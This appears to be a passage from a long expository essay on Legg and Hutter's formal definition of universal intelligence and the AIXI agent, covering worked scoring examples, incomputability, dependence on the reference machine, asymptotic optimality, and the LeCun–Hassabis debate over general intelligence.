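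The reference machine accepts only programs that are not the beginning of any other program, so the weights add up to at most 1. No value exceeds 1 either, so the sum, which is the agent's score, lies between 0 and 1.

### An example with three environments

Suppose only three environments exist. A has a complexity of 2 bits, B of 3 and C of 5, so their weights are 1/4, 1/8 and 1/32. The first agent acts at random and has a value of 0.5 in every environment. The second is a specialist that performs perfectly in C but has a value of 0 in A and B. The third learns and does better in the simpler environments.

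| Agent | Value in A (weight 1/4) | Value in B (weight 1/8) | Value in C (weight 1/32) | Score |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Random | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.203 |
| Specialist | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0.031 |
| Learner | 0.9 | 0.7 | 0.5 | 0.328 |

The learner's score is 0.9/4 + 0.7/8 + 0.5/32, or about 0.328. An agent that was perfect everywhere would score 0.406. The learner does no better than chance in C, but this has little effect on its score, because raising an agent's value in A by 0.1 adds as much as raising its value in C by 0.8.

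The specialist comes last even though it is the only agent that is perfect in any environment. Most of its deficit comes from failing completely in A and B. If it acted at random whenever it didn't recognise the environment, it would score 0.219, slightly more than the random agent. So the ranking mainly rewards competence in simple environments, and mastering a complex one adds only a little to an agent's score.

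Legg points out that, by this measure, a program that can learn to predict only an endless string of zeros or an endless string of ones outranks the chess computer Deep Blue, because environments with such simple strings have far more weight than chess. He calls this "somewhat counter intuitive", but thinks it happens only with artificial specialists, since any human who can play chess can also predict a string of zeros. He adds that, by the same measure, AI had gone backwards as the field turned from simple general systems to powerful narrow ones. He was writing in 2008, but a research group that adopted the formula as its target today would still have reason to make its machine reliable at simple tasks before trying to make it excel at complicated ones.

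### How the sample agents rank

Legg and Hutter test the definition by checking whether it ranks some sample agents sensibly. They start with an agent that acts at random, which they expect to score lowest of any agent that isn't trying to fail. Deep Blue also scores very low, despite its high value in chess, because chess is only one environment and not an especially simple one.

A "basic" agent ranks above both. It keeps a table of how much reward has followed each action after each observation, takes the action with the best record 90 per cent of the time, and otherwise picks an action at random. Legg and Hutter expect it to beat the random agent in almost every environment, because almost all of them have some regularity for it to find.

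One of their own examples shows that it won't always do so. In this environment the agent can go up or down, and it gets a reward only when its action differs from the previous one. The basic agent doesn't remember its previous action and tends to repeat whichever action has been best rewarded so far. Since repeating an action brings no reward here, it will usually do worse than an agent that tosses a coin. A slightly better agent, whose table also covers the last two rounds, can learn to alternate. Legg and Hutter rank it above the basic agent because it can learn everything the basic agent can and more.

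Both of these agents look only one round ahead, so they can miss larger rewards that take two rounds to reach. Suppose an agent at the bottom of a playground slide can rest for a small reward or climb for none. From the top it slides back down and gets sixteen times the reward for resting in that round. All rewards halve each round. An agent that always rests collects a total of 1/16, while one that always climbs and slides collects 1/3. The next agent in the ranking, which has AIXI at the top, adds up its estimated rewards for the next two rounds, so it can learn to climb.

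This order looks right, but Legg and Hutter argue for it informally and don't calculate any scores. They say that for more complicated agents, it is usually hard to tell which of two scores higher. They also don't know where humans would rank. Humans should do well in very simple environments, but much of the human brain handles information from human senses, and some learning programs might do as well in other environments. This uncertainty is a little awkward because Wang required a definition of intelligence to include ordinary people.

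### AIXI

We can also read the formula as a lottery. Someone draws an environment at random, with the weights as the odds, and the agent's score is its expected reward. AIXI is the agent with the highest score. Hutter described AIXI several years before the formula existed. He also constructed an ordering of agents with AIXI at the top, and Legg and Hutter later derived their measure from that ordering. AIXI's maximum score therefore follows from how they built the definition and isn't independent evidence that the definition is right.

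AIXI combines a way to predict with a way to plan. The prediction method comes from Ray Solomonoff, who in the 1960s worked out how to use the universal prior to predict a sequence of bits. He later proved a limit on the method's total error, measured by squaring the difference between the predicted and true probabilities in each round and adding up the results over an endless sequence. The expected total is never more than about 0.35 times the complexity of whatever produces the sequence. For a process with a 100-bit program, the limit is about 35, so the predictions must soon become very accurate.

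The planning method is an exhaustive search, much like that of Shannon's perfect chess player, except that it averages over chance where Shannon's player assumes its opponent makes the best reply. An agent that knew its environment exactly could use this search to find the best action. Hutter replaced the true environment with the universal prior so that the agent could search without this knowledge. In each round AIXI does the following.

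1. It takes its current weight for every computable environment. At the start, this is the universal prior.
2. It multiplies each weight by the probability that the environment gave to the latest observation and reward. An environment that ruled them out drops to zero.
3. For each action it could take next, it works through every possible future and averages the rewards by these weights, assuming that it will also choose the best action in later rounds.
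4. It takes the action with the highest average.

AIXI weighs all the surviving environments together, not just the simplest. Five environments of 12 bits each have more combined weight than one of 10 bits, so if the same action is best in all five, AIXI may take it. It also needs no separate instruction to explore. Genewein, Franklin and colleagues explain in *From AGI to ASI* (2026) that AIXI will try an unfamiliar action when what it might learn is likely to bring more reward later, and will stop exploring once it is certain enough.

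A small example shows the sense in which AIXI is the best agent. Suppose there are only two environments, each with a left and a right button. In the first, which has a 3-bit program, only the left button gives a reward. In the second, which has a 5-bit program, only the right button does. The reward for the correct button is 1/2 in the first round, 1/4 in the second, 1/8 in the third and so on. AIXI begins with weights of 1/8 and 1/32, so it presses left. If it gets no reward, that rules out the first environment, and it presses right from then on. Its value is 1 in the first environment and 1/2 in the second, which gives it a score of 0.141. An agent that tries the right button first has values of 1/2 and 1, so it scores only 0.094, even though it does twice as well as AIXI in the second environment.

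So AIXI is best on the weighted average, but other agents may beat it in particular environments. No agent could be best in all of them. Legg retells an example of Hutter's in which an agent has to choose between two unmarked doors. One leads to plentiful rewards forever, the other to none, and there is no way back. In another environment the doors are swapped, so an agent that chooses correctly in one chooses wrongly in the other.

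Hutter also proved that no other agent does at least as well as AIXI in every environment and better in at least one. But Legg notes that many agents may have this property, and the result doesn't rule out that all of them usually do badly. Another result concerns groups of environments in which some agent can eventually learn to do as well as an agent that knew the environment from the start, such as a group where every mistake is reversible. In any such group, a version of AIXI that considers only the environments in the group will eventually do as well too. The 2007 paper describes this result more broadly, as a guarantee for AIXI in any environment where a general agent can succeed. But the full AIXI must also consider environments where some mistakes are irreversible, and the theorem as Legg states it doesn't cover that case.

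The theorem also doesn't indicate how long the learning will take. Legg's example is a room with many buttons, of which only one gives a reward. With 1,000 buttons, about 10 bits are enough to specify the right one, but an agent without that information will press about 500 wrong buttons on average. With a million buttons, about 20 bits are enough, but the agent will press about half a million wrong ones. Solomonoff's method makes errors in proportion to the complexity of what it predicts, but for an agent that has to act, the number of mistakes can double with each extra bit. This is true of any general agent, even the best possible learner, so it isn't a flaw in AIXI.

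Genewein and colleagues, a group at Google DeepMind that includes Legg and Hutter, now use AIXI as the upper end of a scale. They place artificial general intelligence (AGI) at about the level of a median human and superintelligence far above it, with AIXI as the limit that more powerful machines could approach. They also warn that comparing AIXI with a trained language model is unfair unless AIXI is first given the same training data, because AIXI is a learning method that starts with no experience. Even then, a specialised system might do better on a particular set of tests, and AIXI is certain to do better only as the tests become broad enough.

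### Why no computer can calculate the score or run AIXI

Calculating an agent's score requires the Kolmogorov complexity of each environment. The obvious method is to run all programs, from the shortest up, until one produces the right result. But some programs never finish, and Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no general procedure can identify them all. If a short program is still running after a year, it may be about to produce the result or it may run forever.

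No program can calculate the complexity of every string. Suppose a 10,000-bit program could. With a few more instructions, it could go through all strings in order and print the first one whose complexity is over a million bits. The expanded program would be only slightly longer than 10,000 bits, yet it would print a string that no program shorter than a million bits can print. This is a contradiction, so the original program can't exist.

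The length of any program that produces an object is still an upper limit on the object's complexity. A longer search may find a shorter program and so lower the limit, but in general nobody can know that the search has found the shortest one.

AIXI needs the same weights, and a similar contradiction shows that no computer can run Solomonoff's predictor. If a 10,000-bit program could run it, a slightly longer program could always output the bit to which the predictor gave the lower probability. The predictor would then give each actual bit a probability of at most 1/2, so its squared error would be at least 1/4 per round. After about 14,000 rounds, its total error would exceed the limit that Solomonoff proved for a sequence of that complexity.

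Any agent that a computer can run does badly in some computable environment, namely one that simulates the agent and rewards only the action it is least likely to take. A builder can't eliminate such environments, but can reduce their weight by making the agent more complicated. The environment's program has to include the agent's program, and longer programs get less weight.

Even with the exact weights, planning would be infeasible. With two possible actions and two possible responses per round, 50 rounds could go in about 10³⁰ different ways. Computable approximations to AIXI exist, but Genewein and colleagues say that the brute-force ones need rapidly growing computing power for steady gains in intelligence.

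### Inner workings, understanding and consciousness

The formula depends only on what an agent does, but some philosophers think that behaviour is not enough for intelligence. In 1981 Ned Block described a machine that passes the Turing test by looking up every reply in a gigantic table, yet seems to have no intelligence of its own. Legg and Hutter accept that one could raise the same objection to their measure. They answer that a machine with a very high score can solve a huge range of problems, and that they don't care whether it does so with a clever algorithm or an absurdly large table.

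The objection is a serious one for the definition because such tables exist, at least mathematically. A finite number of environments have nearly all the weight, and in each of them nearly all the reward that AIXI can expect comes within some finite number of rounds. A table that copied AIXI's actions for enough rounds could therefore score arbitrarily close to the maximum. Nobody has a method for filling in the table, and it would be as impossible to build as Vastola's book of best responses. With ten possible responses from the environment in each round, 100 rounds would need about 10¹⁰⁰ entries.

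Someone who thinks intelligence means working things out has good reason to reject a definition under which this table scores almost the maximum. The definition is easier to defend as a target, since anyone who somehow had the table could use it to do almost everything AIXI could do. But it doesn't account for whether a design will fit into a machine of reasonable size, which every builder needs to know.

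John Searle's objection is that a system could perform well without understanding anything. He imagined a person in a room who knows no Chinese but answers Chinese messages by following written rules, so well that people outside believe they are talking to a Chinese speaker. Legg and Hutter reply that if understanding affects performance in some environment, the score already takes it into account. If it doesn't, they say it has no practical importance, and they aren't sure how one would define it.

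This is a good reply if one can observe an agent's performance in every environment, but a real builder sees only a sample. Suppose two programs have answered the same thousand arithmetic questions correctly, one by calculating and the other by recalling memorised answers. They will probably differ on a new question, and the quickest way to tell them apart is to look inside. The AI researcher Ricardo Gudwin, whom Legg and Hutter cite, wanted to evaluate intelligent systems by their architecture for a similar reason: he didn't think testing them as black boxes was sufficient. One can agree with Legg and Hutter that inner workings don't belong in the definition and still treat them as important evidence of how well a system meets it.

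Legg and Hutter consider consciousness, emotion, free will and the soul relevant only if they affect performance, because their goal is to build powerful and flexible machines. They don't deny that these things exist. They expect that creativity affects performance, and think that emotions might.

The reply works if one wants only power and flexibility. A person deciding whether to build the machine may have other concerns. If it could suffer, for example, that would be a reason to hesitate even if the suffering didn't affect its score.

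## Whether the definition gives one ranking of agents

A research group aiming for universal intelligence needs to know which of two agents is closer to it. Ranking them requires choosing a reference machine, because each environment's weight depends on the length of its program on that machine. Legg and Hutter cautioned that the choice could change which agent scores higher, but they expected reasonable machines to differ little. Later proofs, some co-written by Hutter, showed that an unlucky choice can reverse the ranking.

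### Why prediction survives a change of machine

With a 100-bit translator, a change of machine adds at most a constant 100 bits to any environment's complexity. But each extra bit halves the environment's weight, so 100 bits can divide it by about 10³⁰.

Even that does little harm to prediction over many rounds. An extra 100 bits of complexity raise Solomonoff's limit on a predictor's total error by only about 35, which is very little when spread over a million rounds. *A Philosophical Treatise of Universal Induction* (2011) concludes that the choice of machine matters only for short sequences. For those, the choice can determine the prediction entirely, since for any short sequence and any continuation, some machine predicts that continuation.

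A predictor recovers from a bad start because it sees the right answer after every round, whatever it guessed, whereas an agent sees only what follows the action it took. Leike and Hutter (2015) point out in *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality* that AIXI learns to predict the results of its own behaviour, but generally not those of actions it never tries.

Some actions are also irreversible, like the choice between Hutter's two unmarked doors. If the only possible environments were one with the good door on the left and one with it on the right, AIXI would choose the door that is good in the environment with the shorter program. If a different reference machine reversed the program lengths, AIXI would choose the other door. A one-bit difference in length would be enough to decide the choice, and AIXI could not undo it, whatever it learned afterwards.

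### The three environments on another machine

In the earlier example, environments A, B and C had complexities of 2, 3 and 5 bits. On another machine they might have 5, 6 and 1, which makes their weights 1/32, 1/64 and 1/2. The agents behave as before, so their values in each environment stay the same.

| Agent | Value in A | Value in B | Value in C | Score on the old machine | Score on the new machine |
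| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Random | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.203 | 0.273 |
| Specialist | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0.031 | 0.500 |
| Learner | 0.9 | 0.7 | 0.5 | 0.328 | 0.289 |

The specialist moves from last place to first, although no complexity changes by more than 4 bits. On the new machine, failing in A and B lowers its score by less than 0.05.

The learner does at least as well as the random agent in all three environments and better in two, so it scores higher on both machines and would on any other. If one agent did at least as well as another in every computable environment, we could compare them without choosing a reference machine. Leike and Hutter's results, described below, rule out such pairs among agents that behave differently.

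### A machine that favours one environment

The three complexities in the example are invented, but a real universal machine can produce weights just as lopsided. Hibbard (2008) proved in *Distribution of Environments in Formal Measures of Intelligence* that for any computable environment, there is a universal machine on which that environment determines almost the whole score.

On Hibbard's machine, the one-bit program "1" runs the chosen environment. A program that starts with one to ten 0s followed by a 1 never produces anything. If a program starts with eleven 0s, the machine runs the remaining bits as an ordinary universal machine would. The new machine is still universal, since it can do everything the ordinary one can. But the chosen environment has a weight of 1/2, while all the others together have less than 1/1,000. Requiring a longer run of 0s can make their combined weight as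 small as one likes.

If the chosen environment is chess, Deep Blue scores nearly 1/2, almost the maximum on this machine. It easily outranks the program that predicts endless zeros or endless ones, although that program beat Deep Blue in Legg's comparison.

Hibbard also used the construction against AIXI. He imagined an environment with a table of everything AIXI could do in its opening rounds. In those rounds, the environment gives AIXI no reward and gives another agent the full reward. If the measure uses a machine that favours this environment, the other agent can outscore AIXI. AIXI has the highest score only when it uses the same machine as the measure does.

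Hibbard concluded that the measure needs a constraint on the machine to avoid a bias toward particular environments, but he did not want to remove the weights altogether. He proved that, in a finite version of the measure, if environments of the same size have equal weight and never return to an earlier state, every agent gets the same score, which is the average reward. In such a collection, agents can't use the past to predict the future, so learning doesn't help. A useful measure therefore has to favour some environments, and it is difficult to justify which ones.

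### Machines on which AIXI fails

Leike and Hutter studied how a bad machine affects AIXI's behaviour as well as the score. They assumed that each reward lies between 0 and 1, that later rewards count for less, and that each round has finitely many possible actions and observations. Their theorems concern universal priors, which they construct by changing the machine or by mixing environments in new proportions.

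The "indifference prior" works only if the agent cares about a fixed number of rounds, say 50. Every agent then gets the same score on a suitably chosen machine, so AIXI may do anything. The machine uses the first 50 bits of each program as a key to scramble the agent's first 50 actions. Where a key bit is 1, for example, it swaps left and right. For every program that rewards going left, another program of the same length therefore rewards going right, and the two cancel out.

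Leike and Hutter call this machine unnatural because all its programs are longer than 50 bits. The trick also stops working if the agent's lifetime grows while the machine stays the same.

The "dogmatic prior" works for any computable policy, including a foolish one such as doing nothing, and it doesn't need a limited lifetime. Leike and Hutter construct an environment that behaves like the ordinary mixture of all environments as long as the agent follows the policy. If the agent ever departs from the policy, the environment gives a reward of 0 forever, which they call hell. They give this environment 100 times as much weight as the ordinary mixture.

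AIXI then assigns a probability of about 99 per cent to the hypothesis that disobedience leads to hell. The expected value of disobeying is therefore less than 0.01, even if it would bring the maximum reward in all other cases. AIXI will obey as long as the expected value of obeying under the ordinary mixture is more than 0.01. Experience can't correct this belief, because both hypotheses predict the same observations until AIXI disobeys. With a different ratio of weights, the threshold can be any number above zero.

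Suppose AIXI has to predict bits and gets a reward of 1 for each correct prediction. If the dogma is a policy that gets only every third bit right, AIXI will follow it and be right a third of the time, while an agent that tosses a coin will be right half the time. An AIXI that maximized only the next reward would not follow the dogma, because the threat of later punishment would not affect its choices.

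Three results about scores follow.

- **AIXI can score close to the minimum on any given machine.** There are agents that do almost as badly as possible on that machine and that a computer can run, because a table of the worst actions for enough rounds is sufficient. An AIXI whose own prior is dogmatic about such an agent will imitate it.
- **If AIXI's prior is fixed instead, someone can rig the measure.** Nearly all the weight goes to an environment in which AIXI's first action leads to hell and any other first action leads to the maximum reward forever. AIXI then scores close to 0, while the best agents score close to 1.
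- **Any computable agent can score close to the maximum on some machine.** On a machine that is dogmatic about doing nothing, even AIXI does nothing for a long time, so an agent that always does nothing scores almost as much. The maximum itself may be low on that machine.

Pareto optimality doesn't depend on weights or a reference machine, but it can't rank agents. An agent is Pareto optimal if no other agent does at least as well in every environment and better in at least one. Hutter had proved that AIXI has this property, and Leike and Hutter later proved that every agent has it over the class of all computable environments.

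The proof starts with an agent and a rival that is supposed to beat it. The two must act differently after some history of actions, observations and rewards. One can then write an environment that replays this history and afterwards gives a reward of 1 forever if the next action is the one the agent would take, and 0 forever otherwise, so the rival loses there. The program has to store only one history and one action, so this environment is computable even if the agent isn't.

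Combined with Hibbard's construction, this means the choice of machine can reverse the ranking of any two agents that behave differently. There is an environment where one agent does better and another where it does worse, and giving half the weight to either one decides the ranking. On some machine, even Legg and Hutter's basic agent would outrank the improved version whose table covers the last two rounds.

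These are existence proofs, so they don't show that AIXI would misbehave on a reference machine chosen in good faith. Leike and Hutter still think AIXI may serve as a gold standard for AI. But the theorems do mean that "build the agent with the highest score" doesn't specify a single target until someone chooses a reference machine.

### Looking for a natural machine

Early thermometers had a milder form of this problem. Mercury and alcohol thermometers give different readings of how much hotter one room is than another, but the same answer about which is hotter. Thomson's scale made temperature independent of the material in the thermometer. A natural reference machine would similarly remove the arbitrary choice of machine from the measurement of intelligence, and the criterion for a natural machine would presumably exclude those on which chess is a one-bit program.

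Legg and Hutter discussed limiting the reference machine's complexity as one way to find a suitable one. This would exclude a machine with a long, arbitrary environment built in. It is less effective against a dogma about doing nothing, because that policy has a very short description. The limit also requires a choice of how to measure the machine's complexity.

Another possibility is to require short translators between the chosen machine and a standard one. But in the example of the dogmatic prior, any program for the ordinary machine needs at most 7 extra bits to run on the dogmatic one. The translator in the other direction has to describe the policy, but it can also be short if the policy is simple. Leike and Hutter's more basic objection is that the requirement only moves the choice to the standard machine.

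In *Stationary Algorithmic Probability* (2010), Müller tried to find natural machines without assuming a standard. He compared an ordinary machine with a strange one that prints a particular string of a million random bits when given the program "0", and behaves like the ordinary machine after reading a "1". The strange machine needs one extra bit to imitate the ordinary one, but the ordinary machine needs about a million to imitate the strange one, because it must be given the string.

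Müller proposed calling a machine natural if others can easily imitate it. He imagined feeding random bits to a universal machine, so that it turned into one machine after another. If the share of time it spent as each machine settled to a fixed value, that share would measure how natural the machine was. An odd machine would get a small share because random bits would rarely produce it.

Müller proved that the process does not settle down. There is an endless chain of machines in which each is very likely to turn into the next, and the further along the chain the process gets, the less likely it is to leave it. He compares this to a computer virus that keeps making slightly altered copies of itself.

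He also argues that other attempts will fail for a deeper reason. Strings are only names for things, and names can always be exchanged. If a machine has a short program for the string that stands for the coin game and a long one for the string that stands for chess, swapping the strings produces another machine with the same mathematical structure. Which machine is more natural depends on what the strings describe, and neither machine contains that information. Restricting the process to certain sets of machines can make it converge, but by the same argument no one set is the natural choice.

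Others look to the physical world for the missing information. *Ultimate Intelligence Part I* (2015) proposes using the universe itself as the reference machine and measuring a message's complexity by the volume of the smallest machine that can compute it. This replaces an arbitrary choice of machine with a question of physics, but someone still has to explain why the right quantity is volume rather than mass or energy. Hibbard suggests an ordinary programming language with numerical operations, because numbers describe much of the physical world. He defends this choice as useful, and says that our definition of intelligence ultimately depends on intuitions we form by using our minds in that world.

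Bennett (2022), in *Computable Artificial General Intelligence*, attributes the lack of a single ranking to the separation between the agent and its environment. An interpreter stands between them, so an agent may succeed according to its machine but not in reality. Bennett removes the interpreter by making the agent part of the environment and prefers models that apply to the widest variety of tasks. He argues that this measure is objective. But the measured variety depends on which basic programs describe the world, so a critic could ask why those programs are the right ones.

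There is a little experimental evidence that ordinary choices of machine are safe. Legg and Veness turned the definition into a practical test using a small programming language called BF. The first machine they tried gave sensible results, and minor modifications did not change them qualitatively. They acknowledge that this is a single data point. It suggests that a usable machine is not hard to find, but testing similar versions of one language can't show how much the results would differ between two very different languages.

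### Optimality in the long run

An agent is asymptotically optimal if it eventually does as well as the best possible agent in every computable environment. This definition doesn't add up scores across environments, so it needs no weights or reference machine. AIXI isn't asymptotically optimal, because it may stop exploring too early and keep its initial bias, as it does under the dogmatic prior.

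In 2015 Leike and Hutter thought weak asymptotic optimality was the only meaningful notion of optimality left. An agent has this property if the gap between its expected future reward and the best possible shrinks to zero on average over time. The strong form requires the gap itself, not just its average, to shrink to zero. Lattimore had already designed an agent that meets the weak form, BayesExp, which explores whenever it expects to learn enough.

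A year later, Leike, Lattimore and colleagues (2016), in *Thompson Sampling is Asymptotically Optimal in General Environments*, showed that Thompson sampling, a method from 1933, also works. The agent picks one environment at random, weighted by its current beliefs. It acts for a while as if that environment were the real one, then updates its beliefs and picks again. The real environment never loses all its probability, so the agent keeps returning to it. Other environments keep their probability only if they make nearly the same predictions as the real one about what the agent does. Leike and colleagues proved that the expected gap shrinks to zero, whatever positive weights the agent starts with.

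Thompson sampling does not achieve the strong form. If a path has always been blocked but might open at some unknown time, the agent will keep trying it forever, though less and less often, and will lose some reward each time. In *A Strongly Asymptotically Optimal Agent in General Environments*, Cohen, Catt and Hutter (2019) designed an agent called Inq that achieves the strong form, provided it looks only a limited distance ahead. So some agents are optimal in a sense that does not depend on the reference machine.

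This sense of optimality is a poor substitute for a ranking because it separates agents that have the property from those that don't, but doesn't rank the agents that qualify. It also sets no time limit, so an agent could do nothing useful for a billion rounds and still qualify. Leike and colleagues would prefer guarantees for a finite time, but they think these are likely impossible without further assumptions about the environment.

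They give an example in which long-run optimality requires large early losses. Suppose there are 1,001 levers. The first always gives a reward of 0.99. One of the others gives 1, but nobody knows which, and the rest give nothing. Over 1,000 pulls, an agent that always chooses the first lever collects only 10 less than an agent that knew the best lever from the start. Thompson sampling tries about 500 levers before it finds the best one, so it collects about 500 less.

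Traps are a more serious problem. The definition compares an agent with the best possible agent in the same position, so an agent caught in a trap, where it can never get another reward, counts as optimal. Leike and colleagues add that an asymptotically optimal agent has to explore every trap, in case it contains a large reward.

Cohen, Catt and Hutter (2020) formalized this worry in *Curiosity Killed or Incapacitated the Cat and the Asymptotically Optimal Agent*. They assumed that no course of action in the real environment leads to nearly perfect rewards forever. An asymptotically optimal agent can then never rule out that an action it hasn't tried recently would lead to something better, so it has to keep trying everything. They proved that, with probability 1, any given event, including the agent's own destruction, will either happen or become permanently out of reach.

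If each dangerous experiment carried a 1 per cent risk of destruction, the agent would have a 37 per cent chance of surviving 100 of them and about a 0.004 per cent chance of surviving 1,000. It can avoid eventual destruction only if it loses the ability to run such risks. Cohen and colleagues call this loss incapacitation, because anyone who can act freely in the real world has some way to destroy themselves.

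They responded by designing an agent that leaves exploration to a mentor and eventually does at least as well as that mentor. This guarantee is more modest, and it depends on the choice of mentor. Asymptotic optimality does not depend on the reference machine, but it is the wrong criterion for a builder, who cares what happens while the agent is still learning and whether it comes through intact.

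### Fixing the machine by convention

The remaining option is to accept that the score is relative and agree on a reference machine, as athletes agree on the points table for the decathlon. A different table would sometimes change the winner, but everyone knows the table in advance and can compare results. Leike and Hutter accept that the score is relative and describe AIXI as a relative theory of intelligence, but they don't propose a standard machine.

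Solomonoff went further and considered subjectivity desirable. According to *Ultimate Intelligence Part I*, he found an objective universal device but rejected it because it contained no prior information. In his view, the choice of machine should reflect what an agent already knows.

Agreement might be easier if the knowledge were explicit. *A Philosophical Treatise of Universal Induction* suggests putting a long record of what people already know, perhaps all of science, before the data. Any sequence is then long, so the choice of machine hardly affects predictions. This works well for prediction, but it doesn't always fix dogmatic priors, because a record of observations can't be used to distinguish two environments that predict exactly those observations and differ only in what would happen if the agent disobeyed.

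A convention also limits what a proof about scores can establish. *Intelligence via ultrafilters* (2019) argues that a structural property of the measure would have to either depend on the specific choices in the definition or be general enough to hold despite them. A property that depends on those choices would partly describe the convention, and a more general one would probably be weak.

For practical work, it may be enough to agree on a reference machine. Two groups that use the same one can compare their agents and check each other's results, and the score is objective in that sense. But a group that adopts a machine on which chess is a one-bit program hasn't made a mathematical mistake. Anyone who objects to that choice has to appeal to what people want agents for, which includes more than chess.

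## Which environments should count

Legg and Hutter's sum includes every computable environment, and almost none of them matter to anybody. An agent's score rises when it masters an arbitrary game of lights and buttons, even though this is no use to a hospital that wants help reading scans. Universal intelligence is success across all computable environments, whereas general intelligence, as most people mean it, is success across many environments that matter to someone. A specialised skill, like Deep Blue's chess, is success in one environment or a few similar ones.

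### LeCun, Hassabis and the word "general"

In December 2025 two prominent AI researchers argued in public about whether general intelligence exists. Yann LeCun, a Turing Award winner who was then leaving Meta, said on a podcast that it doesn't. According to The Decoder's *Yann LeCun calls general intelligence "complete BS"*, he thinks people use the phrase to mean human-level intelligence, and that human intelligence is highly specialised. For example, machines easily beat people at chess because people lack the speed and memory to search a huge tree of possible moves, while robots still can't do what any cat can.

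Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, replied on X that LeCun was "just plain incorrect" and was confusing general intelligence with universal intelligence. He accepted that any finite system has to specialise to some degree, but he called brains "extremely general", because a system with the right architecture can in theory learn anything computable, given enough time, memory and data. He thinks human brains and large AI models come close to such an architecture. He was impressed that people had invented chess at all, with brains that evolved for hunting and gathering.

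Hassabis is right that the two ideas differ, but he also uses "general" in his own sense, to describe what a system could learn with unlimited resources rather than how well it does in the environments people care about. A 1980s home computer with unlimited memory and a program that tries every possible hypothesis in turn would be general in this sense, but it might not learn anything useful within a human lifetime.

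Two months later, LeCun and three co-authors made this reply at more length in *AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence* (Goldfeder, Wyder et al., 2026). They argue that even if the brain is roughly a Turing machine, people have finite memory, time and attention, so they can handle only a tiny fraction of possible problems. In their view, people feel general because they can't perceive their blind spots. For example, a panel of 30 switches has about a billion settings, some of which might be dangerous. Most ways of choosing the dangerous settings have no pattern, so a person could learn them only by memorising a billion answers. People are very bad at problems like this, but that rarely matters to them.

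Goldfeder and colleagues want the field to replace general intelligence with a goal they call superhuman adaptable intelligence. Such a system could learn to exceed humans at any task humans can do, and to do useful tasks that humans can't. They would measure this intelligence by how fast the system learns new skills. Their main evidence for specialisation is AlphaFold, which made dramatic gains in predicting protein structures because its designers built and trained it for that one purpose. They also say that training on several tasks at once can make a system worse at each, although it can help when the tasks share some structure. They doubt that a single system built to predict protein structures and fold laundry would match a specialist at either task.

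Goldfeder and colleagues reject Legg and Hutter's definition as infeasible. They argue that a system that spreads finite energy over infinitely many tasks will have almost none for each. This would be a serious problem if every task counted equally, but Hibbard points out that on any reference machine, a finite number of environments determine all but a tiny part of an agent's score. A builder who wanted a high score would concentrate on those. The measure can still be useful even if nobody can get a perfect score. Goldfeder and colleagues also complain that the definition emphasises ability over adaptability. This is unfair, because an agent enters each environment without knowing which one it is, and one that learns faster will usually collect more reward.

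Their goal is less specialised than their paper's title suggests. A system that can learn any human task must be a very broad learner, even if it specialises each time it learns one. Hassabis also has a broad learner in mind. The two sides differ on which tasks the learner should be able to master and how quickly, and AlphaFold's success doesn't settle either question.

### No free lunch

Both sides in this dispute appeal to the no-free-lunch theorem, which David Wolpert and William Macready published in 1997. They proved that all optimisation algorithms perform equally well on average over all finite problems. Suppose, for example, that an agent presses a left or a right button in each of four rounds and earns 1/4 for each correct press. There are two possible environments, and left is correct for the first three rounds in both. In round 4, left is correct in the steady environment and right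 is correct in the switching environment. Two agents both press left three times, then one presses left again and the other presses right. Each agent earns 1 in one environment and 3/4 in the other, so their averages over the two environments are equal.

| Agent | Value in the steady environment | Value in the switching environment | Average with equal weights | Score with weights of 1/32 and 1/256 |
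| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Continues with left | 1 | 0.75 | 0.875 | 0.034 |
| Changes to right | 0.75 | 1 | 0.875 | 0.027 |

If every environment has equal weight, the agent that learned from the first three rounds gains nothing from it, because for every environment where a pattern continues, there is another where it breaks.

Hibbard's proof that all agents tie in a finite version of the measure relies on a similar pairing. It matches an environment that gives a reward of 1 for a particular action in a particular internal state with one that is identical except that it gives 0 at that point. Because states never repeat, the agent cannot have learned from earlier experience which of the two environments it is in. If both have the same weight, the reward in one and the missed reward in the other cancel out. The same pairing works for every state and action.

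The condition that states never repeat matters because, if an environment could return to a state, an agent might remember what had worked there and do it again. Hibbard defends the condition by arguing that the second law of thermodynamics prevents the universe as a whole from ever repeating exactly. People can still learn because new situations resemble old ones and tend to turn out similarly. Equal weights remove that advantage, because environments where similar situations turn out differently count just as much.

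Legg and Hutter answer that the theorem assumes equal weights, while their weights are very unequal. In the table's last column, the steady environment has a 5-bit program, and the switching environment's program is 3 bits longer because it has to describe the exception. The agent that expects the pattern to continue now scores about a quarter more than the other agent.

This fully answers the claim that the theorem makes a universal measure impossible. But the measure still depends on the weights, since the first agent wins only because the steady environment has more weight. Goldfeder and colleagues similarly conclude that a method performs well only if its assumptions suit its problems. They take this as support for specialisation, but it could equally support a general method, provided the problems people care about have enough in common.

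### Why simple environments should count for more

Legg and Hutter's weighting rewards agents for using Occam's razor, which people generally consider rational. That doesn't show that the razor is good advice about the world.

In *A Decision Theoretic Perspective on Artificial Superintelligence*, the economists Dominitz and Manski (2025) welcome the idea of judging intelligence by decisions across many environments. But they know of no serious foundation for the belief that simpler environments are more likely to be real. They also find "simplicity" too vague, and ask why scientists should pick one hypothesis when they could report what each plausible hypothesis predicts.

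The universal prior deals fairly well with the last two complaints. Kolmogorov complexity is exact once someone has chosen a reference machine, and AIXI keeps every hypothesis that fits its observations. The question of likelihood is harder. Dominitz and Manski observe that simple and complex things exist side by side, with particles forming galaxies and individuals forming nations. A very short program might produce all of this, as a short formula produces a fractal, but an agent works in only one small part of the universe. A program for a particular office or patient also has to specify which part, and that may take many bits.

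Their own specialty, missing data, shows where the weighting matters most. Suppose 60 per cent of the people in a survey answer a question, and 55 per cent of those say yes. The true figure is 33 per cent if everyone who didn't answer would have said no, and 73 per cent if they would all have said yes. Asking ten times as many people won't narrow this range if the same share stay silent. Researchers often assume that the silent people resemble those who answered, which gives 55 per cent. The problem is common. In the US Current Population Survey, more than 40 per cent of answers about income are missing.

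Dominitz and Manski think a conclusion becomes less credible as the assumptions behind it become stronger. They are also dissatisfied when researchers spread probabilities over several possible assumptions, because there is often little basis for choosing the probabilities. The universal prior is a weighting of this kind. An agent considering an action it has never tried is in much the same position as a survey researcher who has to rely on such assumptions, so its initial weights largely determine what it expects.

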